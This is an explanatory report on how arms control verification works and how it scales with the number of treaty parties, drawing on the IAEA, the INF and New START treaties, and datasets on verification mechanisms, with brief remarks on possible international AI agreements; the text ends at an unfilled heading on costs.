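# How Treaty Verification Changes with the Number of Parties

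## What treaty verification involves

Treaty verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to a treaty are complying with it. This definition comes from *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre. States have mostly used verification for agreements about weapons, such as those covering nuclear missiles, chemical stockpiles, tanks and test explosions. It helps catch violations, and the risk of being caught gives states a reason not to cheat. It also gives states that have kept their word an official way to show it.

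States verify because they lack trust in each other, and trust sometimes follows, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a study from a Vienna research centre. The prospect of good checks can also persuade a state to sign a treaty. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the United States and China could cooperate on more AI risks if each could check on the other. Verification cannot provide certainty in any field, so negotiators look for enough confidence to act on. How much they need depends on how dangerous a violation would be and how badly the parties get along.

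### From obligation to response

The wording of a treaty obligation determines much of how it is verified. *How to control?*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, distinguishes limits on quantity, such as the number of tanks or warheads, from limits on properties, such as the range of a missile. A total ban is usually the easiest rule to check because a single sighting of the banned item proves a violation, whereas checking a cap requires counting the items.

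What states can check also influences what they agree to ban. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed ending all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. Their 1963 treaty therefore allowed underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. States can also make agreements without any checks. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but included no procedure for disputes or enforcement. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

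When a treaty provides for checks, the parties normally begin with declarations, which are formal reports of what each state holds and where. The first declaration sets a baseline, and later ones update it. For example, if a state declares 35,000 troops and must cut 10 per cent in the first year, its next declaration should show 31,500, and all the parties know which number to check. Many treaties also require notifications, which are messages about particular events such as a military exercise or the movement of a weapon. Without declarations or notifications, an inspector who arrives at a base can describe what is there but has nothing to compare it with.

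Monitoring supplies the information for the comparison. Some of it needs no permission. A state can watch another without entering its territory by using its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which are called national technical means. The term is something of a euphemism because, as UNIDIR and VERTIC explain, it can cover everything a state's intelligence services know, and negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Other methods need the monitored state's consent. These include cameras in a plant, seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and tags on every permitted weapon. Tags are useful for treaties with a numerical limit. If each permitted missile carries a tag that nobody can copy, an inspector who finds one untagged missile has found a violation and need not count the rest.

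In an on-site inspection, inspectors enter a facility for a limited time. The treaty specifies in advance how much notice they must give, where they may go and which instruments they may bring. Routine inspections follow a schedule, so the host can prepare. Short-notice inspections leave the host less time to prepare, but they do not imply wrongdoing. A party requests a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation at a particular site, so the request is an accusation. UNIDIR and VERTIC think that states rarely achieve the ideal of "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and that such inspections are rarely even desirable. According to Mayhew and colleagues, inspection protocols tend to forbid whatever they do not expressly allow.

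Somebody then has to judge what the evidence means. A count that is off by one may come from a clerk's mistake, a disagreement about what the treaty covers, or a deliberate breach. Two states usually take such questions to a joint commission that meets in private. The commission can act only if both agree, so a serious dispute may deadlock it. The aggrieved state must then choose its own response, up to leaving the treaty. A treaty with many members normally gives the question to an executive body. That body can ask for an explanation, approve a further inspection, suspend some of the benefits of membership and, in the worst cases, pass the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

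### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if the items on it exist and are what the state says they are. It is complete if it lists everything the treaty requires the state to list. Checking correctness and checking completeness take different kinds of work.

Inspectors can check whether a state's declaration is correct by visiting a sample of the declared sites. If a state declares 100 sites and has lied about 10 of them, inspectors who visit 10 at random have about a two in three chance of reaching at least one of the false ones, and more visits improve the odds. But the sample is drawn from the state's own list, so it can never include a site that the state left out. To find an undeclared site, inspectors need some other lead, such as a satellite picture, a purchase record, an informant or chemical traces in the environment. If they find nothing, they may still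 have looked in the wrong places, so showing that a state has hidden nothing is much harder than confirming what it has declared.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. For two decades it had in practice concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, but in 1991 it emerged that Iraq also had a secret weapons programme. Soon afterwards the IAEA faced a related problem in South Africa, which had voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons. It had to establish that the government's account of the finished programme left nothing out. South Africa let inspectors go anywhere at any time, which allowed them to reconstruct what the programme had done.

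Few states offer that much. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, nobody can deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates closely. But a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate. The other parties can learn something from a refusal, though not where to look. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA lists the detection of undeclared material or activities "in the State as a whole" among its objectives, and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

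In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had accepted both the IAEA's comprehensive agreement and the additional protocol, which widens the agency's access to information and places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of these states remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. These unfinished evaluations are not evidence of violations, but they mean that the IAEA had not yet established whether declarations were complete for nearly half of the states that had granted it wider access.

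Completeness has been less of a concern in treaties between nuclear rivals. Mayhew and colleagues describe arms control as concerned mainly with declared weapons and agreed limits, whereas completeness is central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The difference is probably partly because past treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough for satellites to see, so national technical means gave each side some protection against a hidden force. Warheads are much smaller, and a treaty that counted them would lose much of that protection.

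### Who does the inspecting

Inspectors can be officials of another party's government or work for a body that the treaty creates, as the Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The parties can also delegate inspection to an existing body, as they did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the IAEA, which had been founded more than a decade earlier, in 1957. Delegation avoids the need to build a new institution, but the existing body's mandate may fit the treaty less well. Mayhew and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons organisation has authority over its whole treaty, while many questions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty fall outside the IAEA's mandate and go to the parties' review conferences.

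Mutual inspection, in which two rivals inspect each other, became familiar during the Cold War. The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles used it, as did the later New START, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. Each government limits its demands because it knows it must open its own bases to the same degree as the other's. Each also relies on its own people's reports. The arrangement is fairly easy to manage, but it produces no neutral verdict and excludes other countries. At a workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, participants from states without nuclear weapons objected that checks between nuclear powers require everyone else to take those powers' compliance on trust.

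An inspectorate serving many states uses international civil servants, who apply common rules, instead of a rival's officers. *Verification and implementation*, the next chapter of the same online course, says that opponents monitor a bilateral treaty themselves, while a multilateral one often needs more complex institutions. Members normally share the cost roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, and states with no satellites of their own get information they could never have collected. Even the strongest states benefit. UNIDIR and VERTIC judged that the United States, despite its skill in detecting underground explosions, could not match the international network for monitoring nuclear tests without spending vastly more. Equal treatment is expensive because the inspectorate has to check the many states that nobody suspects as well as the few that somebody does. Capable states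 also keep monitoring for themselves, so the two models overlap in practice.

### Four measures for comparing systems

Cost, the simplest of the four measures to state, includes the inspectors' salaries and equipment, each state's spending on its own satellites and analysts, and the disruption at a plant or base that must stop work for a visit. After a point, extra spending improves verification less and less. Continuous monitoring of every chemical plant in the world would be very expensive, and UNIDIR and VERTIC think that declarations, data analysis and random inspections verify compliance well enough for much less.

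Intrusiveness is how far the checks reach into a state's affairs, including matters unrelated to the treaty. Even the data needed for verification can be dangerous to share, because a detailed, current list of missile locations helps the other side target the missiles as well as verify their number. States try to limit intrusiveness through managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while the host covers unrelated equipment or switches off certain computers.

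Trust in the inspector is separate from trust between the parties. Two enemies may both accept a third body's findings if they think it competent, impartial and discreet, but they may reject even accurate findings if they think it biased. This makes outside help risky for an inspectorate. It can learn a lot from one government's satellite pictures, but if it comes to depend on them, other parties have grounds to doubt its independence.

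The last measure, the chance of detecting cheating in time to respond, matters most because a system that fails on it is of little use, however cheap and discreet. UNIDIR and VERTIC ask whether there is a reasonable chance of finding "a militarily significant violation in time for action to be taken". What counts as significant depends on the treaty. Hiding 10 per cent of an arsenal means hiding 400 warheads if the state keeps 4,000, and only 10 if it keeps 100, but Mayhew and colleagues stress that the consequences of an undetected violation grow as arsenals shrink. Once every country has supposedly disarmed, one or two hidden warheads could matter strategically. A modest chance of detection may still deter a government that fears exposure, but it will do little to deter one that does not care about getting caught.

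Only part of verification can be measured. *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) notes that the IAEA works with a defined quantity of material (roughly what one bomb needs), a time limit based on how fast a state could turn that material into weapon-usable form, and a probability of detection. People disagree about the right values but use the same units. The paper finds no comparable agreed measures for the rest of nuclear arms control. Any comparison between a two-party system and a large inspectorate therefore rests partly on judgement, especially about trust and intrusiveness, which have no standard units.

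### What an AI agreement might limit

An agreement on AI could apply to chips, to training compute or to the models themselves. For chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses shared export controls and processors that run finished models well but train new ones badly. A rule on training compute would set a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run would need monitoring or would violate the agreement. For models, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of requiring developers to test how much future systems would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Completeness is a problem for AI agreements too. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as violations require less computing power.

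## Estimating how the workload grows with the number of parties

The workload of verification depends partly on who inspects whom. If all n parties have the right to inspect one another, each can inspect n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) inspecting relations, however often the parties use that right. A common inspectorate needs only n relations, one with each party.

| Parties | Relations if every party inspects every other | Relations with one inspectorate |
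|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 30 | 870 | 30 |
| 191 | 36,290 | 191 |

The last row has about as many parties as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By this count, two states gain nothing from an inspectorate because there are two relations either way, and they would have to pay for a new organisation. An inspectorate saves more as the treaty grows. A thirty-first state joining a treaty of 30 adds 60 relations if all inspect all, but only one if there is an inspectorate.

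Each relation requires preparation, however many visits take place. The inspecting state needs people who know the host's facilities and language, and the host needs escorts who know what each foreign team may see. In a treaty with 30 parties, every state would have to be ready for 29 foreign teams. In practice, few states would use all their rights, because allies have little reason to inspect each other and a treaty can cap visits with quotas. So n(n − 1) gives the maximum number of relations, but it is a poor estimate of how many visits will take place.

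### Spreading a fixed budget over more sites

Inspectors' workload depends more on the number of sites than on the number of relations, because they spend their time at sites. Suppose that a treaty's budget covers 40 inspections a year, that each state has 100 sites, and that one site violates the treaty. The inspectors pick 40 different sites at random and recognise the violation if they reach it. With two states there are 200 sites, so the chance of finding the violation in a year is 40 in 200, or 20 per cent. With ten states there are 1,000 sites, and the chance falls to 4 per cent.

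Inspectors have more opportunities to detect a violation that continues for years. If they draw a new sample every year for ten years, they have an 89 per cent chance of reaching the site at least once with two states, and 34 per cent with ten states. Whether a decade is soon enough depends on what the violator can do in the meantime.

The ten states would need 200 inspections to get back to 20 per cent a year. Two states that fund 40 inspections pay for 20 each, so if eight newcomers do the same, the ten will fund exactly 200. The chance of detection therefore falls only if the budget grows more slowly than the membership.

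The ten states could also make the 200 visits themselves, each sending teams to 20 sites picked at random from the 900 that belong to the other nine. Some visits would duplicate others, but the chance that at least one team reaches the violating site would still be about 18 per cent. Duplication reduces the chance of detection more when inspections are frequent. If each state could make 100 visits, a single inspectorate could use the combined total to cover all 1,000 sites, while ten states choosing separately would miss the violating one about 35 per cent of the time.

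At the lower rate of inspection, states lose far more by keeping their findings secret than by duplicating inspections. Any one state's teams have only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the violating site, so a state that hears nothing from the others knows much less than the ten know between them. A common inspectorate removes most of this problem if it reports to all the parties. States that inspect each other would need a separate agreement to share what they find.

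These estimates assume that all ten states have the same number of sites worth visiting, which is seldom true. If only three of them have any, the inspectors can concentrate on 300 sites, and the chance rises to about 13 per cent. The other seven states add little work. The workload therefore depends more on the number of relevant sites than on the number of signatories.

The seven states still need some attention, because a state that declares no sites may have a hidden one. If the inspectors set aside 10 of their 40 visits for those states, they have 30 left for the 300 declared sites, and the chance of finding a violation there drops to 10 per cent. How many visits to set aside depends on how likely a hidden site is and on whether the inspectors have any leads on where it might be.

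### False alarms

More parties also produce more false alarms, meaning evidence that looks like a violation when there is none. If each party has a 2 per cent chance of setting one off each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with n parties is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 4 per cent for two parties, 18 per cent for ten and 98 per cent for 190.

The two-party treaty has a false alarm about once in 25 years, while the treaty with 190 parties has nearly four a year. Two governments might be able to improvise a response, but an organisation with 190 members needs to start with staff and a routine procedure for working out which alarms are real.

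Whether a single alarm becomes less believable as a treaty grows depends on how likely the new parties are to cheat. If they are as likely to cheat as the original ones, real violations increase in proportion to false alarms, and each alarm is as believable as before. But if most of the new parties have no relevant sites and no wish for the banned weapon, nearly all the alarms they set off will be false.

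The inspectorate could demand stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. To bring the yearly chance of a false alarm among 190 parties down to the 4 per cent that applies with two parties, it would have to cut the rate for each party from 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Repeating a laboratory test might achieve some of that at little cost. Beyond that, a stricter standard usually means missing more real violations.

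The formula also assumes that false alarms are independent. If all the inspectors use the same faulty instrument, false alarms will come in clusters, with more years without any than the formula predicts and an occasional year with many accusations.

### What theory predicts

Political scientists have approached the same question by studying institutions. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, assumes that states deliberately design institutions to solve the particular problems they face. Abbott (1993), in *Trust but Verify*, had already applied this idea to how arms control treaties produce information. Koremenos and his colleagues turn the assumption into a list of conjectures, based on existing models but not formally derived.

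One conjecture is that centralisation increases with the number of parties. Centralisation here means that a single body carries out some of the tasks, even if it only collects reports. This body replaces many two-way negotiations and can stop members from duplicating each other's work. It can also tell every member who has broken the rules, so a violator has to worry about the whole membership and not only the state it has harmed. The International Coffee Organization, for example, gathered reports from importing countries on what exporting countries had shipped.

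Another conjecture is that each state has less control as the number of parties grows. In a two-party commission, either side can block a conclusion. If each of 190 members could do the same, the body would seldom reach one, so a state that joins a large treaty has reason to accept that the others may outvote it. In return, no other state can block a decision alone.

Koremenos and colleagues use "number" to cover differences in capability as well as the count of states. They observe that many states may be nominally involved in an issue while only a few drive it. The example in which three out of ten states have relevant sites illustrates the same point. By their definition, a treaty with 190 members and five serious arsenals may in some respects resemble one with only five members.

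Large numbers also encourage free-riding, in which a state enjoys a benefit and leaves others to pay for it. This can happen with monitoring whenever all parties receive the results. Suppose that an inspection costs $100,000 and is worth $30,000 to each party. With two parties, the inspection is not worth its cost, since its total value is $60,000. With ten, the total value is $300,000, but no party would pay $100,000 for its own $30,000 benefit, so the inspection happens only if they agree to share the cost. They could do this through fixed contributions to an inspectorate. A state with an unusually strong interest might pay for everything itself, but it could then choose what to inspect and which findings to share.

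Theory is less clear on whether larger treaties should have more verification or less, because there are plausible reasons for both. A larger treaty includes more parties that don't know each other well, which gives them more reason to want checks. But each added check also makes joining more burdensome, so negotiators who want a large membership may settle for weaker verification.

The evidence for the conjectures about the number of parties is thin. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, compared the conjectures with eight case studies by other scholars. Two of the studies supported the link between the number of parties and centralisation. Only one tested whether individual states' control declines as the number grows, and it found that states in the international aviation regime kept their control as membership grew. Conjectures involving number came up only five times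 across the eight studies, none of which concerned arms inspection.

A later test used far more treaties, a random sample of 235 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) report it in *Information & International Agreements*, a draft whose results they call very preliminary. They checked whether each agreement set up any monitoring of compliance and, if so, whether anybody other than the member states did the monitoring.

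The number of parties made little difference to whether an agreement had any monitoring. In the model, going from two parties to the sample average raised the probability of monitoring by about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The effect on outside monitoring was clearer. For agreements where states have a reason to cheat or face a similar problem, and cannot easily see what the others are doing, the same increase in parties raised the probability of outside monitoring from 63 to 71 per cent (p < 0.001).

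Difficulty in seeing what others do had a much larger effect, raising the probability of outside monitoring from 33 to 71 per cent where the other problems were also present. Koremenos and Raustiala explain why by comparing police patrols with fire alarms. Where violations are easy to hide, as at a secret chemical weapons plant, somebody has to look for them regularly, as a police patrol does. Where the victims notice a violation, as an importing firm notices an unfair trade barrier, they can raise the alarm and nobody needs to patrol. Where everyone can see it, as with a nuclear test above ground, states can rely on their own observations. A treaty of this last kind could add a hundred members and need hardly any more inspectors.

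The study provides limited evidence about inspectorates for two reasons. It counts private investors who bring claims under investment treaties as outside monitors, and those treaties usually have only two parties, which probably obscures the effect of the number of parties. The comparison also stops at the average number of parties, so it provides little evidence about a treaty that nearly every state has joined.

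### What arms control treaties contain

The most detailed figures on arms control come from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* project has built a database of arms control agreements since 1817, with a separate dataset on the mechanisms that verify them. A mechanism is one provision for checking, so a treaty can contain several. In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 researchers, practitioners and students to analyse the data over two days for lessons about AI. The resulting pieces are short, but they report the counts clearly.

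*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 rely on party-on-party inspection. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53 per cent rely on party-on-party inspection, 26 per cent use a body that the treaty set up and 21 per cent use an existing outside body. Institutional inspectors account for 47 per cent of the multilateral mechanisms and 5 per cent of the bilateral ones.

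This is the pattern we would expect from the counting argument, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give much the same explanation in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. They argue that two parties can manage mutual inspection, but that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. They add that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Still, more than half of the multilateral mechanisms are party-on-party. Having more than two parties makes an inspectorate more likely but not necessary, at least at the sizes these treaties have reached.

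The two kinds of inspector also do different work. Treaties assign 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data to institutional bodies, which handle only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer from this that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are in dispute. That is a reasonable reading, but the data cover only what treaties provide for and do not show whether anyone has used the right to a challenge inspection. With only 13 cases, two or three treaties could also account for most of the difference.

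Institutional inspectors also more often have access to a whole area, while provisions for parties to inspect each other concentrate on particular items. This difference may be due as much to the weapons as to the inspectors. Two states that have agreed to limit missiles need to count and measure them, but an inspectorate looking for signs of a banned activity may need to see the rest of the plant.

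Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of parties that inspect each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They mention the IAEA's cameras and seals, and the 337 facilities that monitor the world for nuclear tests. A seismic station that detects explosions can serve every party at once, and its cost hardly changes when another state joins, whereas a visit covers only one site on one occasion. Remote monitoring could therefore break the link between membership and cost seen in the earlier examples, but only for activities that a sensor can detect.

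By contrast, all 10 clauses in the dataset that forbid interference with national technical means are in bilateral treaties, as are all 7 that forbid concealment from them. These clauses gave the United States and the Soviet Union some assurance that each could keep watching the other from space. Under a multilateral treaty without such clauses, a state can still use its satellites, but the other parties have not promised to leave the satellites alone or to keep weapons visible to them.

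*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the overall strength of verification. It scores each of the 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based mainly on how many mechanisms it has, how deep the access goes, whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. Three bilateral treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has far more members, scored 19. The paper concludes that "multilateral contexts produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons."

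The scores do not show that adding parties weakens verification. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, which gives points for provisions on national technical means. Clauses protecting those means appear only in the bilateral treaties. The scores also depend on the chosen weights, which readers can change with a tool the team provides.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which came fourth with a score of 49, is an exception. It had several parties, but it limited only Iran's programme, so the inspectors could put nearly all their effort into one country. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the superpower treaties to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks. If they are right, strong verification came from the relationship between the two states rather than from there being only two parties.

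### Regressions on the number of parties

In *21st Century Trust Issues*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, San Diego, Moheb (2021) tested the effect of the number of parties more directly. Moheb assembled 45 arms control agreements from 1925 to 2010, 15 of them bilateral, and recorded which of five verification methods each one provided for. From least to most intrusive, these were national technical means, exchange of information, automatic monitoring devices, inspections that the host can refuse, and inspections that it cannot. Moheb then counted the methods in each agreement, giving a total between zero and five.

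In Moheb's thesis, the total number of verification methods in an agreement fell slightly as the number of parties rose, by about 0.004 of a method for each extra party, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Moheb had expected larger agreements to use more methods because their members trust each other less and can share the cost. When Moheb fitted separate lines to the regional and the worldwide agreements, both sloped upwards, so the overall decline may come from differences between types of agreement rather than from adding parties within a type. However, the separate groups are small, and the thesis reports no significance tests for their lines.

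Treaties with more parties were less likely to include national technical means. Each extra party lowered the predicted probability of including them by 0.22 percentage points (p = 0.045), or about 42 points between a treaty with two parties and one with 191. The decline was steeper and statistically stronger (p = 0.006) when Moheb controlled for the parties' combined power and the presence of a third-party verifier. With the same controls, inspections that the host cannot refuse also became rarer as the number of parties grew (p = 0.015).

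The adjusted results need some caution. Moheb measured power by adding up the parties' shares of the world's military and industrial strength. That total tends to rise as more states join, so a regression on 45 cases cannot easily separate the effect of power from the effect of the number of parties. Testing five methods, each at the usual 5 per cent level, also gives about a 23 per cent chance of at least one spurious result if the tests are independent. The simple result for national technical means was only just significant at that level, but it is more convincing because the Uppsala data show an effect in the same direction.

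Moheb's thesis also found that agreements with a third-party verifier were 35 percentage points more likely to include inspections that the host can refuse (p = 0.018). After Moheb controlled for the third party, the number of parties had almost no effect on these inspections. Larger treaties may get more of them because they tend to have inspectorates, though states may also create an inspectorate because they have already decided on inspections.

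Another difficulty is that Moheb's count for each agreement includes every state that ever joined, sometimes decades after the negotiators had settled the rules. States that joined later cannot have influenced the original design. As Moheb acknowledges, the design may even have influenced the number of parties, because light verification makes a treaty easier to join.

### Separating number from rivalry

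In both collections of treaties, those with more parties rely more on institutional inspectors and less on national technical means. Neither collection shows that a larger membership by itself leads to more checking or less. But both are small, and the Uppsala figures are weaker evidence than 99 independent cases would be, because several mechanisms often come from the same treaty. The number of treaties is also slightly uncertain, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues give it as 33, while the other two teams give 31.

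The dataset on verification is also selective, because it includes only treaties that have verification. In a separate analysis of 128 agreements, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found no oversight for 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate. If some large groups of states tried to agree on checks and gave up, the dataset will contain little trace of those attempts and could make large memberships appear easier to manage than they are.

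The most serious problem is that one pair of states dominates the bilateral cases. Most of Moheb's bilateral agreements are between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, as are the three highest-scoring treaties in the Uppsala data. These two states had large nuclear arsenals, a long rivalry and the best satellites. Their treaties also tended to limit missiles and launchers, which are visible from space. Many of the multilateral treaties deal with chemicals, germs or nuclear material, which a satellite can rarely identify, and most of their members had no satellites. National technical means would probably be rarer in those treaties even if each had only two parties.

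To isolate the effect of the number of parties, one would compare two-party and many-party treaties on the same weapon between similarly hostile states. Very few such comparisons are possible. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe comes fairly close, since it limited tanks and other heavy weapons for 30 states, most of them from two opposing alliances. Moheb credits it with four of the five methods, including national technical means. Of the two SALT agreements of the 1970s, which had only two parties, one has one method and the other has two.

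## Setting up checks between two states

The SALT agreements used few verification methods because the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in. For most of the early Cold War, Moscow treated inspection as spying. It also objected to American reconnaissance satellites until it put its own into orbit in 1962, and it continued to refuse most inspections after that. This account comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). The United States accepted the refusal because it was confident in its satellites. Over the next four decades, the two states added checks as they began to limit things that satellites could not count.

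### Counting from space

SALT I, an interim agreement of 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines). The ABM Treaty, which the two leaders signed on the same day, restricted defences against such missiles. Launchers were convenient to limit because a satellite can photograph a silo during the months it takes to build. SALT I did not limit spare missiles, which a satellite cannot photograph inside a warehouse, or warheads, which it cannot count under a nose cone.

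Both agreements banned interference with national technical means and deliberate concealment from them. Otherwise a state could have blinded a satellite or put a roof over its silos without breaking either agreement. The two governments also set up a Standing Consultative Commission for doubtful cases.

By the end of the 1970s, American politicians disagreed about whether this was enough. The standard during SALT had been "adequate" verification, meaning high confidence of catching any violation large enough to matter militarily. The Reagan administration wanted a very high chance of catching any violation at all. The Congressional Budget Office thought critics of the old standard had partly misjudged the problem, because US intelligence had already found the activities they complained about, such as the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the difficulty was getting Moscow to change its behaviour. Still,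 inspectors could do things satellites could not, such as look inside buildings and measure what came out of a factory.

### Inspectors at bases and factory gates

The INF Treaty, in force from June 1988, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many missiles and launchers it had at each base, and inspectors had 60 days to check these figures. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, US teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, while Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections. Inspectors later watched the host burn, blow up or cut up its missiles, and returned to check the emptied bases. Each side could also visit declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The host had about nine hours' warning of which base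 the visitors had chosen.

Factories were harder to check. The plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway cars, so nobody could tell from the outside which missile a canister held.

The solution, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, was to let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant. They could watch its exits round the clock for up to 13 years but could not go in. They measured and weighed railway cars big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. They also had the right to scan the missile through its canister. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres,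 so the scan had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres. The X-ray machine arrived only in early 1990, and Moscow worried that it would also reveal secrets about the SS-25.

The United States had no plant with the same problem, because it assembled nothing that resembled its banned missiles. To keep the rights equal, it let Soviet inspectors monitor a factory at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and the inspectors checked the large loads with a tape measure and a fixed rod. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their inspectors in Utah, and the American commanders often flew to Magna to see it for themselves, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.

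### Notifications, identifiers and quotas

START, which the two sides signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers. It counted warheads by attribution, meaning that every missile of a given type counted as carrying a set number of warheads. This rule simplified the count but could overstate the total, because a missile carrying four warheads still counted as ten if that was the number set for its type. Ten times a year, inspectors could look at the front end of a missile to confirm that it carried no more than its attributed number.

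START expired in December 2009. New START, in force from February 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those without missiles. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a code of letters and numbers that its owner could not change. The owner had to notify the other side when a missile or bomber moved or changed status, for example when a missile went into a silo. Both sides used these notices to update a shared database. An inspector who read the code on a missile could therefore check whether that particular missile was supposed to be there.

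| Agreement | Soviet or Russian sites open to inspection at the start | Routine inspections allowed per side each year | Permanent factory monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | None | None | No |
| INF | 133 bases | 20, falling to 10 | Yes |
| START | 70 facilities | 28 | Yes |
| New START | 35 facilities | 18 | No |

New START allowed fewer inspections than START, but it had half as many Russian facilities to cover. If every visit went to a different facility, US inspectors could reach 51 per cent of them in a year, compared with 40 per cent under START. Some visits also combined tasks that had required two visits under START. But New START had no factory monitors, so each side depended more on the other's notifications to learn about new missiles.

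The two states used their full inspection quotas. In the seven years to February 2018, they carried out 252 inspections, or 18 each per year, according to the Arms Control Association. They also exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, or about 2,100 a year.

### One New START inspection

Gottemoeller's article *New START* describes how an inspection was supposed to work. Gottemoeller was the chief US negotiator and wrote it while the Senate was deciding whether to ratify the treaty, so it presents the system favourably. But the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out many of the same steps in more detail.

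To inspect a Russian missile base, a US team notified Russia that it was coming and flew to an agreed airport, without yet saying which base it would inspect. At least two of the inspectors had to speak Russian. Russian officials examined the team's equipment, which included tape measures, torches, tamper-proof seals and neutron detectors, and could impound anything that might serve another purpose.

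Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Russia then had one hour to freeze movement there, after which no missile or mobile launcher could leave. This was the main protection against cheating, because Russia had almost no time to hide violations after learning which base would be inspected.

At the base, Russian officers briefed the inspectors on the number of warheads on each deployed missile and on which launchers were empty. The inspectors then chose one deployed missile and one empty launcher, if there were any. They watched the chosen missile continuously while the hosts prepared it.

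If the missile was in a silo, the inspectors used a satellite navigation receiver to check that the hosts had taken them to the right one. Russia provided the receiver, and the inspectors had tested and sealed it at the airport. Its reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres in latitude.

The hosts then exposed the front of the missile, with covers over the objects on it. The inspectors could see the covers beforehand, and in some cases measure them, to make sure one cover did not hide two warheads. They counted the covered objects and compared the total with the figure from the briefing. If the hosts said an object was a decoy or ballast, they could use a neutron detector to show it was not nuclear. An object that passed this test did not count towards their limit, so the hosts had a reason to offer it.

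The inspectors also read the missile's identifier from a spot their escort chose. They could not take photographs, but if they had a question about an object or building, they could ask the escort to photograph it with a Russian camera, and both sides signed the prints. The inspection report recorded any disagreement and the other side's reply. The teams did not have to settle the matter there, since their governments could take it to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission.

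The inspectors never saw a bare warhead, so they learned little about its design. They counted the warheads on only one missile per visit, so they could easily miss a few missiles that each carried an extra warhead. The treaty did not count warheads in storage, so it limited how many each side had on its missiles but not how many it could load later.

### What the checks cost

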